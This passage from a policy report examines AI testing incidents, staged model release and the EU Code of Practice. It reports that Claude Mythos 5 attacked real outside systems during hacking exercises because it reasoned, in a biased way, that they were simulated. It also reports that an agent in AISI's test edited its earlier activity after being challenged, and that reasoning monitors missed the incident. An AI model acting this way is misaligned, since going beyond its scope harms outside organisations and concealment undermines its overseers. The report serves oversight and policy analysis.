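 because models also call real systems simulated. Mythos 5 did so throughout the July incident, and OpenAI has found statements of this kind in 0.76% of its internal traffic, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend counting bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has written that nothing is at stake.

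### How Anthropic changed its mind

In July, Anthropic first described its own incidents as closer to operational failures, saying that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the exercise. In September, it withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

The main evidence comes from a test in which Anthropic's researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of output from the incident separately. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled about 1% of them that way. It could evidently recognise the signs, but it interpreted them differently once it was committed to a plan. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning and names recklessness as the second fault. AISI's researchers use the term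 "motivated reasoning" for much the same thing. They compiled 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave about the maintainer, all of which supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. One of them treated the date, 2026, as a sign of a fake environment.

Anthropic also reran parts of the incident with changes. When it added stronger evidence that the systems were real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, the share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. The model still acted against outside targets in roughly 45% of replays, about the same rate as before. When Anthropic added a single line stating unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet, the model abandoned the original plan in every replay, although in 22% of them it looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

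The timing of an instruction also mattered. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. This may help explain why one line worked in Anthropic's replays while 16 additions to a summary failed in AISI's, though the two studies dealt with different incidents. It also makes such tests harder to standardise, since two teams could put the same sentence in different places and report very different rates.

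In Anthropic's rebuilt exercise, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30% of the time. In AISI's simulations, they did so 1% and 0.3% of the time, respectively. The scenarios and definitions of harm were different, so the gap doesn't mean that either team made a mistake. Both teams found that Mythos 5 was the worst of the Claude models they tested, so for now the rankings look more trustworthy than the rates.

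Anthropic considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack and filters provide further protection. Some evidence for this comes from a second search of about 481 million transcripts, which picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access for closer review and found no further incidents of similar severity. But the transcripts came largely from testing and training, so they are limited evidence about customers' use. Anthropic also acknowledges that its checks before release gave no warning of misalignment this severe. It had never tested Claude on an exercise that had mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. It has since added one, which should catch a repeat of this incident but may not catch other kinds.

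Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its own four incidents, but in AISI's incident the agent edited its earlier activity after someone challenged it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) acknowledges that the model's unsanctioned actions in the nine runs affected real people and organisations.

### METR's review of the claim that the risk was low

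In its risk report, Anthropic made the much broader claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026. METR reviewed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

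METR was much more critical of the method. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's approach would have detected a higher risk. METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, based on examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version.

It is reasonable to argue that a model is safe because it lacks the ability to cause a catastrophe, but this argument weakens as models become more capable. Developers will then need evidence that a model which could cause a catastrophe wouldn't, and METR found that part of Anthropic's case inadequate. Monitoring may not make up for inadequate evidence either. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to classify the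 environment as simulated. Its live monitors, which can block an action as it happens, did catch the behaviour reliably.

### What AISI changed before it resumed testing

AISI paused its highest-risk hacking tests after the incident. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), published on 1 October, announced that it could resume most testing after completing a first phase of work with support from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. It had made three changes:

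- *Internet access:* AISI now has tighter controls on what agents can reach. In its August plan, access was to become something that staff must actively justify.
- *Monitoring:* AISI watches tests as they run. In July it had relied on general security monitoring, which raised the alarm only after the fact.
- *Design:* AISI has reassessed how it designs tests and their environments. Its plan was to assume that a capable model may go beyond its task, and to check that the intended solution works.

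Others have since published similar advice. *Safe AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes putting the sandbox inside a second barrier, with monitoring between the two, so that testers can relax safeguards inside the sandbox without endangering anyone outside. The Australian government's *Securing AI testing environments* (12 November 2026) tells organisations to rehearse an emergency shutdown, use credentials they can revoke quickly, and avoid relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards.

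### What a rule could require of a test

Much of this advice is ordinary computer security, and a regulator could require it now. An inspector can check isolation by trying to reach an outside address from inside the test environment. That check might have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents, which the company believes would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. Where a test needs the internet, the regulator could require a list of permitted destinations and a named person who approved it. The inspector can check live monitoring by planting a harmless but forbidden action and timing how long the alarm takes.

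Incident reports are also ready, and AISI published one a week after discovering the problem. But a deadline that starts at discovery allows long delays when companies find incidents late. Anthropic didn't find its January incident until August, because nobody had looked at the relevant transcripts and its first search, in July, missed them. A rule should also require companies to keep transcripts of high-risk tests and search them regularly. Reports should include the number of runs as well as the number of incidents, since ten bad runs out of 122 and ten out of 141,006 call for different responses.

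These measures have a short track record in AI testing, but they don't depend on anyone understanding why a model misbehaves. AISI (2026) likewise says its own precautions have to prevent harm whether or not models behave as expected.

A rule that declared a model safe based on its behaviour in tests would be much harder to defend. If a regulator required a model to make no attacks in 300 simulated runs, GPT-5.5 would pass, although it seems to have made none mostly because the attacks were difficult. Opus 5.5 would also pass, but nobody yet knows how much of its good record depends on recognising the test. The rule would also give developers a reason to train on similar scenarios, which could teach a model to recognise the test without improving its behaviour elsewhere.

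A regulator could still require developers to run such tests and publish the number of distinct scenarios, the upper bound on the failure rate, the share of runs in which the model mentioned a test or a simulation, and the model's stated reasons for stopping. It could also require an investigation whenever a model attacks someone outside the exercise.

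## Staged release, from GPT-2 to restricted versions of frontier models

In a staged release, a developer first gives a model to a few people, which can show how it behaves when tests before release can't settle the question. The developer can also choose early users who benefit from going first. Early access can give security teams, for example, time to repair their software before attackers have a model of the same strength.

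### GPT-2 in four steps

In February 2019, OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2 but withheld the full version because it feared misuse. MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought this a smart precaution and others a publicity stunt. In May, OpenAI began to call its approach a "staged release". Over nine months it published four versions of increasing size:

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility of the model's text, out of 10 |
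|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | No score given |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

The scores come from a survey by Cornell University, one of four research partners with access to the unreleased full version. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute looked at how extremists could use the model, the University of Oregon worked on tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether software could recognise the model's text. OpenAI said in August that it planned to release the full version within a few months, but that a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million version could change this plan. It didn't specify which findings or how much malicious use would do so.

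In November, OpenAI reported that Middlebury had trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, but said it had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. It also argued that the full version's text was only marginally more credible than that of the version already available. That comparison is sensible for a single decision, but when it is applied at every step, marginal increases can add up to a large one, which is the "boiling frog" problem.

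The lack of evidence of misuse offered limited reassurance, because OpenAI had published the model's weights and couldn't monitor people running GPT-2 on their own computers. It couldn't reliably recognise the output either. Its detector caught about 95% of the full version's text, and OpenAI thought a usable system would need an accuracy of 99.9% or more. If 1% of a million online posts are machine-written, a detector that correctly classifies 95% of each kind will flag 9,500 machine-written posts and 49,500 human ones. At 99.9%, it will flag 9,990 machine-written posts and 990 human ones.

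Each step was also irreversible. If someone had found a serious problem with the August version, OpenAI could have held back the November one but couldn't have recalled the copies people already had. It couldn't control what other groups did, either. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and by November others had released larger models. OpenAI finished the schedule anyway, partly to give other developers a complete example of a staged release.

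That example didn't lead to a standard procedure. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, found no standard time frame for staged releases and noted that substantial research on a model's effects can take weeks, months or years. Developers may not have that long. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and the weights leaked 12 days later.

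### How software companies decide when to stop

Large software companies have released updates in stages for many years. They send a new version to perhaps 1% of users, compare its error rate with the old version's, and widen access if the rates are close. Engineers call this a canary release.

Suppose a service handles 100 million requests a day, and the old version fails on one request in 1,000. If an update is equally reliable and receives 1% of the traffic, it should produce about 1,000 failures in a day, give or take 32 (one standard deviation). The company might automatically return to the old version if there are more than 1,100 failures. An equally reliable update would exceed that limit by chance less than once in a thousand releases. An update that fails 30% more often would almost certainly exceed it, after causing about 300 extra failures instead of the 30,000 that a full release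 would cause in a day.

Staged rollout of a software update works because computers can count the failures, the first users resemble the rest, and the company can undo the update in minutes. A developer that hosts its own model can also undo a release in minutes, but it often lacks the other two advantages. Successful misuse of a model doesn't register as an error. And if the developer picked the first users for their trustworthiness, they are unlike the rest, so a month without incidents among 200 security teams is poor evidence of what criminals will do.

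Rare harms would be hard to detect even if the early users were typical. If one conversation in ten million leads to serious harm, a first stage with a million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including even one case.

### From Project Glasswing to two versions of one model

Anthropic designed its recent releases mainly to gain time. Willison noted that on 7 April 2026 the company announced Claude Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. It gave the model to the members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. The launch partners included Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic expected other developers, possibly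 less careful ones, to have similar models soon.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, reported that the programme's first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that about 150 more organisations would soon join. A week later, the company released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had said less than three months earlier that no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model.

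The original partners had 63 days before the public got a model of this class, and the new partners had about a week. Security researchers usually give a software maker around 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The filters on Fable made the short interval less worrying, because they were meant to keep the public from using the model's hacking skills. But the defenders' remaining advantage then depended on those filters working.

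On 12 June, three days after the release, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including the company's foreign employees. CADE's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* explains that the directive, issued under export-control powers, did not require a general shutdown. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), the company said the government's letter arrived at 5:21 pm without details of the national security concern.

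Anthropic later restored access in steps. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the product page for that line of models, records that a set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after government approval. The episode shows that a developer can withdraw a hosted model worldwide within hours, which would have been impossible if Anthropic had published the weights. It also shows that a withdrawal can be crude when a company can't separate one group of users from another.

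Anthropic kept the two-version arrangement for the September and November releases. Organisations working on cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the Mythos version.

### Who gets the less restricted version

In October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into its Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that its public models block most cybersecurity work, because the skills needed to find and fix a flaw are the same ones an attacker needs to exploit it. The programme relaxes these blocks at three levels, which Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders*, describes:

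| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can apply | Organisations that protect their own systems, open-source maintainers, researchers with a record of reporting flaws | Internal and government red teams, security testing firms | A limited group of verified organisations |
| What it adds | Malware analysis, incident investigation, checking flaws | Simulated attacks on systems the user has permission to test | Tests of high-risk systems, such as power grids and interbank transfers |
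| Individuals | Yes | Not at present | No |
| Review | A few days | A few weeks | By Anthropic together with the US government |

At the second level, the filters still stop users from deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. Existing Glasswing members moved to the third level without a new review for models they already used. Members generally have to let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse. *Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program 3단계 개편* (2026), a summary on a Korean developer forum, adds that by 15 December Defense Access users must adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the passwords that let programs connect to the model. These two requirements make it harder for an attacker to get around vetting by stealing an approved user's account.

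Anthropic also measured the effect of the first level by giving Claude Opus 5.5 ten multistage hacking challenges, with five attempts at each. Under the public safeguards, the filters blocked all 50 attempts at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and the other four succeeded. An auditor could repeat this test at each level, so a rule could require developers to publish the results.

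OpenAI has comparable programmes called Daybreak, for cyberdefence, and Rosalind, for the life sciences. It offers stronger capabilities to defenders and researchers who pass a review, and counts this among its protections against attackers. It also announced a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, on 5 November, according to its *Safety* news page.

In both cases the developer largely decides whom to trust. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed giving that decision to a neutral "staged release board". It argued that outside auditors might soften their findings for fear of losing early access, and that an independent board would choose a wider range of testers. The proposal would suit a stage meant for learning about a model, but when the aim is to protect critical software, a developer may reasonably favour the companies that maintain most of it.

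### A classified test before release

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the US government a role in staged release by setting up voluntary tests of models' hacking ability. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains how the process should work. National security agencies create a classified set of tests, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the standard and decides which models are "covered frontier models" under it. Developers are then asked to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to "trusted partners", who get it before everyone else.

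Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, reported on 4 August that the government had finished the framework. The order is public and describes the broad process and the 30-day limit, but it gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The government has not published the tests or the standard that makes a model "covered".

The Federation objects that the NSA director both writes the standard and judges models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes that federally funded research centres with security clearances, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards. These centres already work with the agencies involved and don't depend on AI developers for money. The Federation also wants NIST to publish criteria for trusted partners. The extra review would take time, but the centres already have the staff and secure facilities.

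Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued to see the framework. In *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, reported that the government had handed over 132 pages with nearly everything of substance blacked out. The nonprofit's lead lawyer called such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse". The White House official quoted in Stanciuc's report didn't address this complaint, saying only that the framework had met its deadline and that talks on the next steps had begun.

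There is a good argument for keeping the tests secret, because developers could train on published questions and foreign governments could learn which attacks the NSA worries about most. The argument for secrecy is much weaker for the criteria used to choose which companies get early access to a valuable product. The Federation's proposals would keep the tests classified and still let outsiders see whether the government was applying its admission rules consistently.

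### Staff as the first users

Long before an outside partner sees a model, the developer's own staff are using it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A report in a Japanese newspaper, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), sets out the safeguards at each stage:

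| Stage | How people use the model | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Training, tests and research in isolated systems | Isolation and monitoring |
| Internal deployment | Ordinary work by staff, outside the isolated systems | The model's own training to behave as intended, filters, monitoring |
| External deployment | Use by individuals and organisations generally | The same training, filters, investigations after the fact |

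A model must pass a safety review of its behaviour and safeguards before it moves to the next stage. Before internal deployment, OpenAI tests whether the model tries to get round restrictions, and replays records of real programming work to see how the model tends to act. Before external deployment, OpenAI repeats attacks on the safeguards and publishes a system card. Outside testers also examine the most capable models.

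Each stage of a release has more users than the last, but it isn't necessarily more dangerous. During internal deployment, a model can have access to the internet and the company's Slack messages, source code and infrastructure, which is more access than almost any customer would allow. Internal research can also involve unusually large experiments, such as the one in which OpenAI set 10,000 agents to work on the Navier–Stokes problem. A company that treats internal use as a small, safe trial is probably underestimating its scale and risk.

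The research stage does have a stop rule much like that of a canary release. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, it alerts the security team and halts the work automatically. OpenAI can automate this because reaching the internet is a definite event that a computer can detect. The company's Control Room, a central system for managing research work, stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. On 20 September, before OpenAI announced Control Room, an agent in training sent a message to an outside chatbot. The monitors detected this within 15 minutes, but OpenAI took about two and a half hours to stop the work. It then paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October.

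OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that the company's existing pre-release evaluations had not caught. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. This is the best case for staging as a way to learn, because the company found the failures while relatively few people were using the model and changed its practice as a result.

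### Waiting 60 to 90 days

Internal use matters even more when a model helps build its successor. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, though he opposes a general pause.

Earlier cases give some idea of what a company could do in that time. METR's assessment of research at Anthropic took 78 days, so it would fit into 90 days but not 60. An eight-week laboratory trial would fit only if everything were ready on the first day. A search for past misbehaviour might take much longer, since Anthropic found its January incident in August. The wait would also be about as long as the 69 days between Anthropic's last two Fable releases.

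The disadvantage of waiting depends on whether competitors wait too. If the length of task that models can complete keeps doubling every 3.6 months, a competitor that didn't wait could increase it by a factor of about 1.5 in 60 days or 1.8 in 90. That is a strong reason to make any wait apply to everyone.

A waiting period is easier to codify than most practices in this field because an inspector could check it from access records. The trigger is harder to codify, because "much stronger" needs a definition and every measure of general ability has problems. A waiting period also doesn't determine what the developer does after it ends. A developer could find something alarming on day 80 and still comply by waiting another ten days.

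### What should trigger the next step

None of these schemes has a published, measurable result that lets a model advance. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from deploying a model with "High" capability until the risks are "sufficiently minimized". Its Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. ISO and IEC forbid similar wording, "sufficiently strong", in standards. The framework can still have real consequences. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its top level of hacking ability, "Critical", which required stronger safeguards. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* reported that the company had already stopped one kind of training for two weeks and put its largest planned training run on hold.

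OpenAI has since argued for stricter rules. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and says the company is still writing a framework to codify this. OpenAI has also proposed that developers agree on a series of capability limits and show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify the exact limits or how a developer would qualify to pass them.

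A definite rule for moving from approved organisations to the public might look like this invented one:

> We will release the model generally after at least 30 days of restricted use, if reviewers have read 10,000 randomly chosen sessions without finding a serious unauthorised action, and if outside testers have spent 300 hours on the public filters without finding a universal jailbreak. If someone later finds a universal jailbreak that we can't fix within 48 hours, we will restrict access again.

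Every number in it can be disputed. If the sessions are independent, 10,000 without a serious action give 95% confidence that the rate of such actions is below about three in 10,000. At ten million sessions a day, that would still allow up to 3,000 serious actions daily. Approved users may also give the model different work than the public would, so the rate could be higher after release.

A regulator could let the developer choose those numbers but require it to write down its conditions before each stage begins, name the person who decides, and publish the reasons for any exception. It could also require practice withdrawals, with a record of how long they take. A model can't be withdrawn once its weights are public, so the conditions for that last step should be the strictest. These requirements would stop a developer from choosing its conditions after seeing the results, though they would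 not show that the conditions are good.

### Whether staging has prevented harm

There is still little evidence that staged release reduces harm. GPT-2 caused no known disaster, but there was no comparison group, and the model may have been too weak to do much damage. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely once such models wrote more reliably and coherently.

Project Glasswing has a more tangible result, as its partners had found more than 129,000 verified flaws by October, according to *Anthropic、Cyber Verification Programを拡張* (三村, 2026). But finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it and users install the fix. On 8 October, six months after the programme began, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk". The risk might have been worse without the programme, and attackers' tools were improving over the same months, so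 a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading.

The head start also ends when another developer releases an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which defenders have an advantage that may be temporary. If it is temporary, how quickly defenders fix vulnerabilities matters more than how many they find.

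A better measure would start with the flaws that attackers exploited after June 2026. Investigators could count how many of these Glasswing partners had found beforehand and how many the partners had repaired in time, then compare the results with those for similar software outside the programme. Anthropic and its partners hold much of the data for the first two counts and could publish totals without describing any unrepaired flaw.

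## The EU Code of Practice and the dispute over codifying early

The EU's AI Act requires developers to evaluate any general-purpose model with "systemic risk" that they offer in the European Union, whether or not the evaluation methods are ready. These are roughly the most capable models. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to meet this requirement.

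The Code's testing duties are in its chapter on safety and security, while the Model Documentation Form comes from a different chapter. Independent experts drafted the safety and security chapter over nine months. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces its text, with a statement by the experts who chaired the work.

### A duty to test, with the method left open

Before a signatory puts a model on the market, it must identify the model's systemic risks, test for them, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risks are acceptable. It must always assess four risks: loss of control, large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If a risk is not acceptable, the signatory may not proceed until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment. It explains all this in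 a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

The chapter requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" and lists benchmarks, red-teaming and uplift studies among the possible methods, but it names no specific benchmark and sets no passing score. The glossary defines best practice as whatever developers of such models accept as best at the time, and the state of the art as the research frontier beyond that. The duty therefore gets stricter as methods improve, without anyone amending the text. A developer that relied today on the multiple-choice biology tests of 2023 would have trouble calling them state of the art, because the best models now score close to the maximum on them.

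The drawback is that a developer has no official list of methods to consult. It has to choose a method, record why it thought the method was good enough, and show that record to the AI Office on request.

The drafters were much more specific about computer security. For example, developers must encrypt stored model weights with at least 256-bit security and check at least every six months who has access to them. A company may use other measures if they achieve the same objective. Security engineers have had decades to agree on such measures, much longer than evaluators of frontier models have had to agree on theirs.

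An ISO or IEC committee would reject some of the Code's wording. The Code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and the ISO/IEC Directives forbid a very close phrase, "sufficiently strong".

### What an enforcer could check in Appendix 3

Appendix 3 of the chapter sets the quality of the tests. It has six main requirements, and the AI Office could check part of each:

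| Requirement | What the AI Office could inspect | What it would still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Internal validity: the result is accurate for the test itself | Sample sizes, repeated runs, checks for leaked test questions | Whether the sample was large enough for the decision |
| External validity: the result is a guide to behaviour outside the test | A description of how the test differs from real use | Whether the differences matter |
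| Reproducibility | The data and code, by running the test again | How close the two results should be |
| Elicitation | Logs of prompts, tools, computing power and time | Whether an attacker would get more out of the model |
| Qualified staff | Degrees, publications, work experience, time allowed | Whether these people are good at this test |
| Independent evaluators | Contracts, accounts, records of the search for evaluators | Whether their access was adequate |

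The idea of judging evaluations this way predates the Code. In November 2024, when no standards for such evaluations existed, Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) proposed the first three qualities in the table and a fourth that Appendix 3 doesn't include.

*Internal validity* is the easiest of those three to check, because much of it is statistics. The glossary lists sample size, statistical power, repeated runs and blinding. An official could calculate that an uplift trial with ten people per group was far too small. The chapter sets no minimum for power, but the 80% that medical researchers usually aim for would be an obvious starting point.

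Developers must also give the AI Office at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five samples can easily miss a fault. If a software fault had spoiled 10% of the runs, five samples would include a spoiled run only 41% of the time (1 − 0.9^5). If it had spoiled 1%, the chance would be about 5%, and the AI Office would need 299 samples for a 95% chance of seeing one.

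*External validity* is much harder to check. According to the glossary, a developer may show it by documenting the test environment, its differences from the real world, and its diversity. But even a complete and honest list of differences doesn't show how much they change the result. Even if AISI and Anthropic both documented their simulated hacking exercises perfectly, an official couldn't tell from the documents which of their very different results for Claude Mythos 5.1 was closer to the model's behaviour in customers' hands.

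The chapter defines *reproducibility* as getting consistent results from the same data, code and conditions. The AI Office could check a benchmark score this way if it had access to the model. It couldn't check an eight-week laboratory trial this way, or a red-teaming exercise by experts, who would already know what had worked. Under the glossary, successful peer review also counts as evidence of reproducibility. That seems generous, since a reviewer can find a study convincing without knowing whether repeating it would give the same result.

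When doing *elicitation*, developers must at least match the skill of the attackers they are worried about and the tools that customers will probably use. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' published reports with this requirement. Anthropic, for instance, reported varying the computing power in its hacking tests and allowing five attempts on some of its biology tests. This is evidence of effort, but it doesn't rule out that a serious attacker would have got more out of the model.

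The chapter does describe one serious attacker in detail, though for the purpose of protecting weights from theft. The attacker is a group comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. Over three months, the group would put in about 650 person-days. Five evaluators working for 20 business days, a period the chapter considers appropriate for most tests, would put in 100. The attackers would spend some of their time on other things, but a test team could easily achieve far less than they would.

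The staffing rules are easy to check. A person can qualify by having a PhD in a relevant field, having designed a widely used evaluation, or having three years of relevant work experience. The 20-business-day period is also easy to check, although an eight-week trial would take twice as long.

*Independent evaluators* must have no financial, operational or managerial dependence on the developer, which an inspector could check in contracts and accounts. A developer can do without them if its model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found nobody qualified. A public call open for 20 business days is one acceptable way to search. A developer that finds nobody must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The larger difficulty is that outside evaluators often get limited access, information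 and time, and the chapter doesn't settle how much of each is "adequate".

The developer sets the pass mark, which is outside Appendix 3. A signatory must define and justify "measurable" levels of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. It must also estimate when a future model will reach the next level and state its assumptions. The AI Office could check that estimate and those assumptions when a company acts on its expectations, as Anthropic did in November.

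### What signing the Code changes

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the underlying duties in the AI Act apply whether or not a company signs. Signatories can use the Code to show how they comply with the Act, while other companies have to show the Commission another adequate means of compliance. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that signatories can expect a lighter administrative burden. It also describes signing as creating a presumption of conformity, meaning that officials would assume the company complies unless they could show otherwise. This contradicts the Code's first objective, which states that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

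The code's signatories include Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to text from the Commission's website that AI for Less Suffering reproduced. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Anthropic has also signed, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. The AI Office chairs a taskforce of signatories that is supposed to keep their interpretations of the code consistent.

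The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for a year. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could demand information, get access to models and order recalls. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the largest developers, the maximum fine is far more than the $1 million per violation that California can impose under SB 53. These powers are only four months old, so it is still largely unclear how strictly the Commission will interpret words like "adequate" and "appropriate".

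Outsiders will also find this hard to judge, because the public gets only a summary of the Model Report, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The AI Office receives the report itself, with redactions only where national security law requires them.

A harmonised European standard would change the legal position, because the Act does grant a presumption of conformity to companies that follow one. In 2023 the Commission asked the European standards bodies for standards on high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, but not on general-purpose models. It is less clear whether the Commission has since requested standards for these models, and no European body seems to have published one. For now, the Code serves in place of a standard. It allows signatories to rely on international standards that cover the same subjects, but the ISO/IEC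 drafts on testing and red-teaming would settle few of the judgements in the table.

### The case for waiting and the case against

People who want to wait worry that a rule will stay in force after the method it prescribes is outdated. The AI Act's compute threshold is an example. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, which only a handful of models exceeded when the Act passed. The Code's chairs drafted their chapter assuming it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies. On the day the Commission published the chapter, they warned that the threshold might cover hundreds of models within a few years and asked the Commission to update it. The threshold is only a count of operations, which is much easier to specify than a test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon.

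A fixed test would probably become outdated sooner. If the EU had required one of the 2023 biology tests, developers would still be running it and learning little from the results. They would also have had a reason to focus on the required test instead of a better one.

AISI favours building up best practice first and turning it into formal standards later. In October it wrote that it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers, but wants to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort. This is partly because it has no regulation to enforce. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, calls its account of current methods a "snapshot" because the science is moving so quickly. In the University of Oxford study *Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, Roberts and Ziosi (2025) see significant ambiguity about what to standardise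 for advanced AI, when, and who should do it.

The argument against waiting is that developers assess their own safety in the meantime. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* points out that several companies had published no safety framework and that many model cards left out safety evaluations. It describes the Code's public summaries as a significant improvement, though full transparency would be better. Waiting also has no obvious end date, because models keep changing and someone can always say that the methods are not quite ready.

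OpenAI has mostly taken this second side. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2026), called for "meaningful action over policy perfection" and for mandatory national rules based on what models can do. OpenAI's paper on cyberdefence proposed adopting the safeguards that people already agree on now, then strengthening the rules with experience. OpenAI also expects its own guidelines for safety documentation to change, and calls full safety cases, the structured arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, an "aspirational north star".

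OpenAI became more specific on 21 September, when its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* called for common measurements and common protocols for reporting incidents, with the United States in the lead. Curi (2026) reports in *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways to track* that safety institutes around the world would help set standards through the US centre at the Commerce Department. The reporting protocols would cover incidents in tests before release as well as in the real world.

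Incident reporting is the half of that proposal closer to being ready, and it mostly needs agreed definitions. Someone would have to decide, for example, whether Anthropic's July disclosure, which involved six runs, counts as three incidents or six. The Code already sets reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, but they run only from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement.

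Common measurements are harder, and a more recent OpenAI proposal shows why. It would use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model reaches a limit, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*. A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain on average as if it were choosing between eight equally likely next tokens. Two laboratories with the same text and model should get the same number. Different developers' models divide text into tokens differently, but researchers know how to correct for that when comparing them. Perplexity is therefore repeatable, but it is a weak indicator of danger because a model can get better at predicting text without getting better at hacking. Further training can also improve a model's hacking ability while making its predictions of ordinary text worse.

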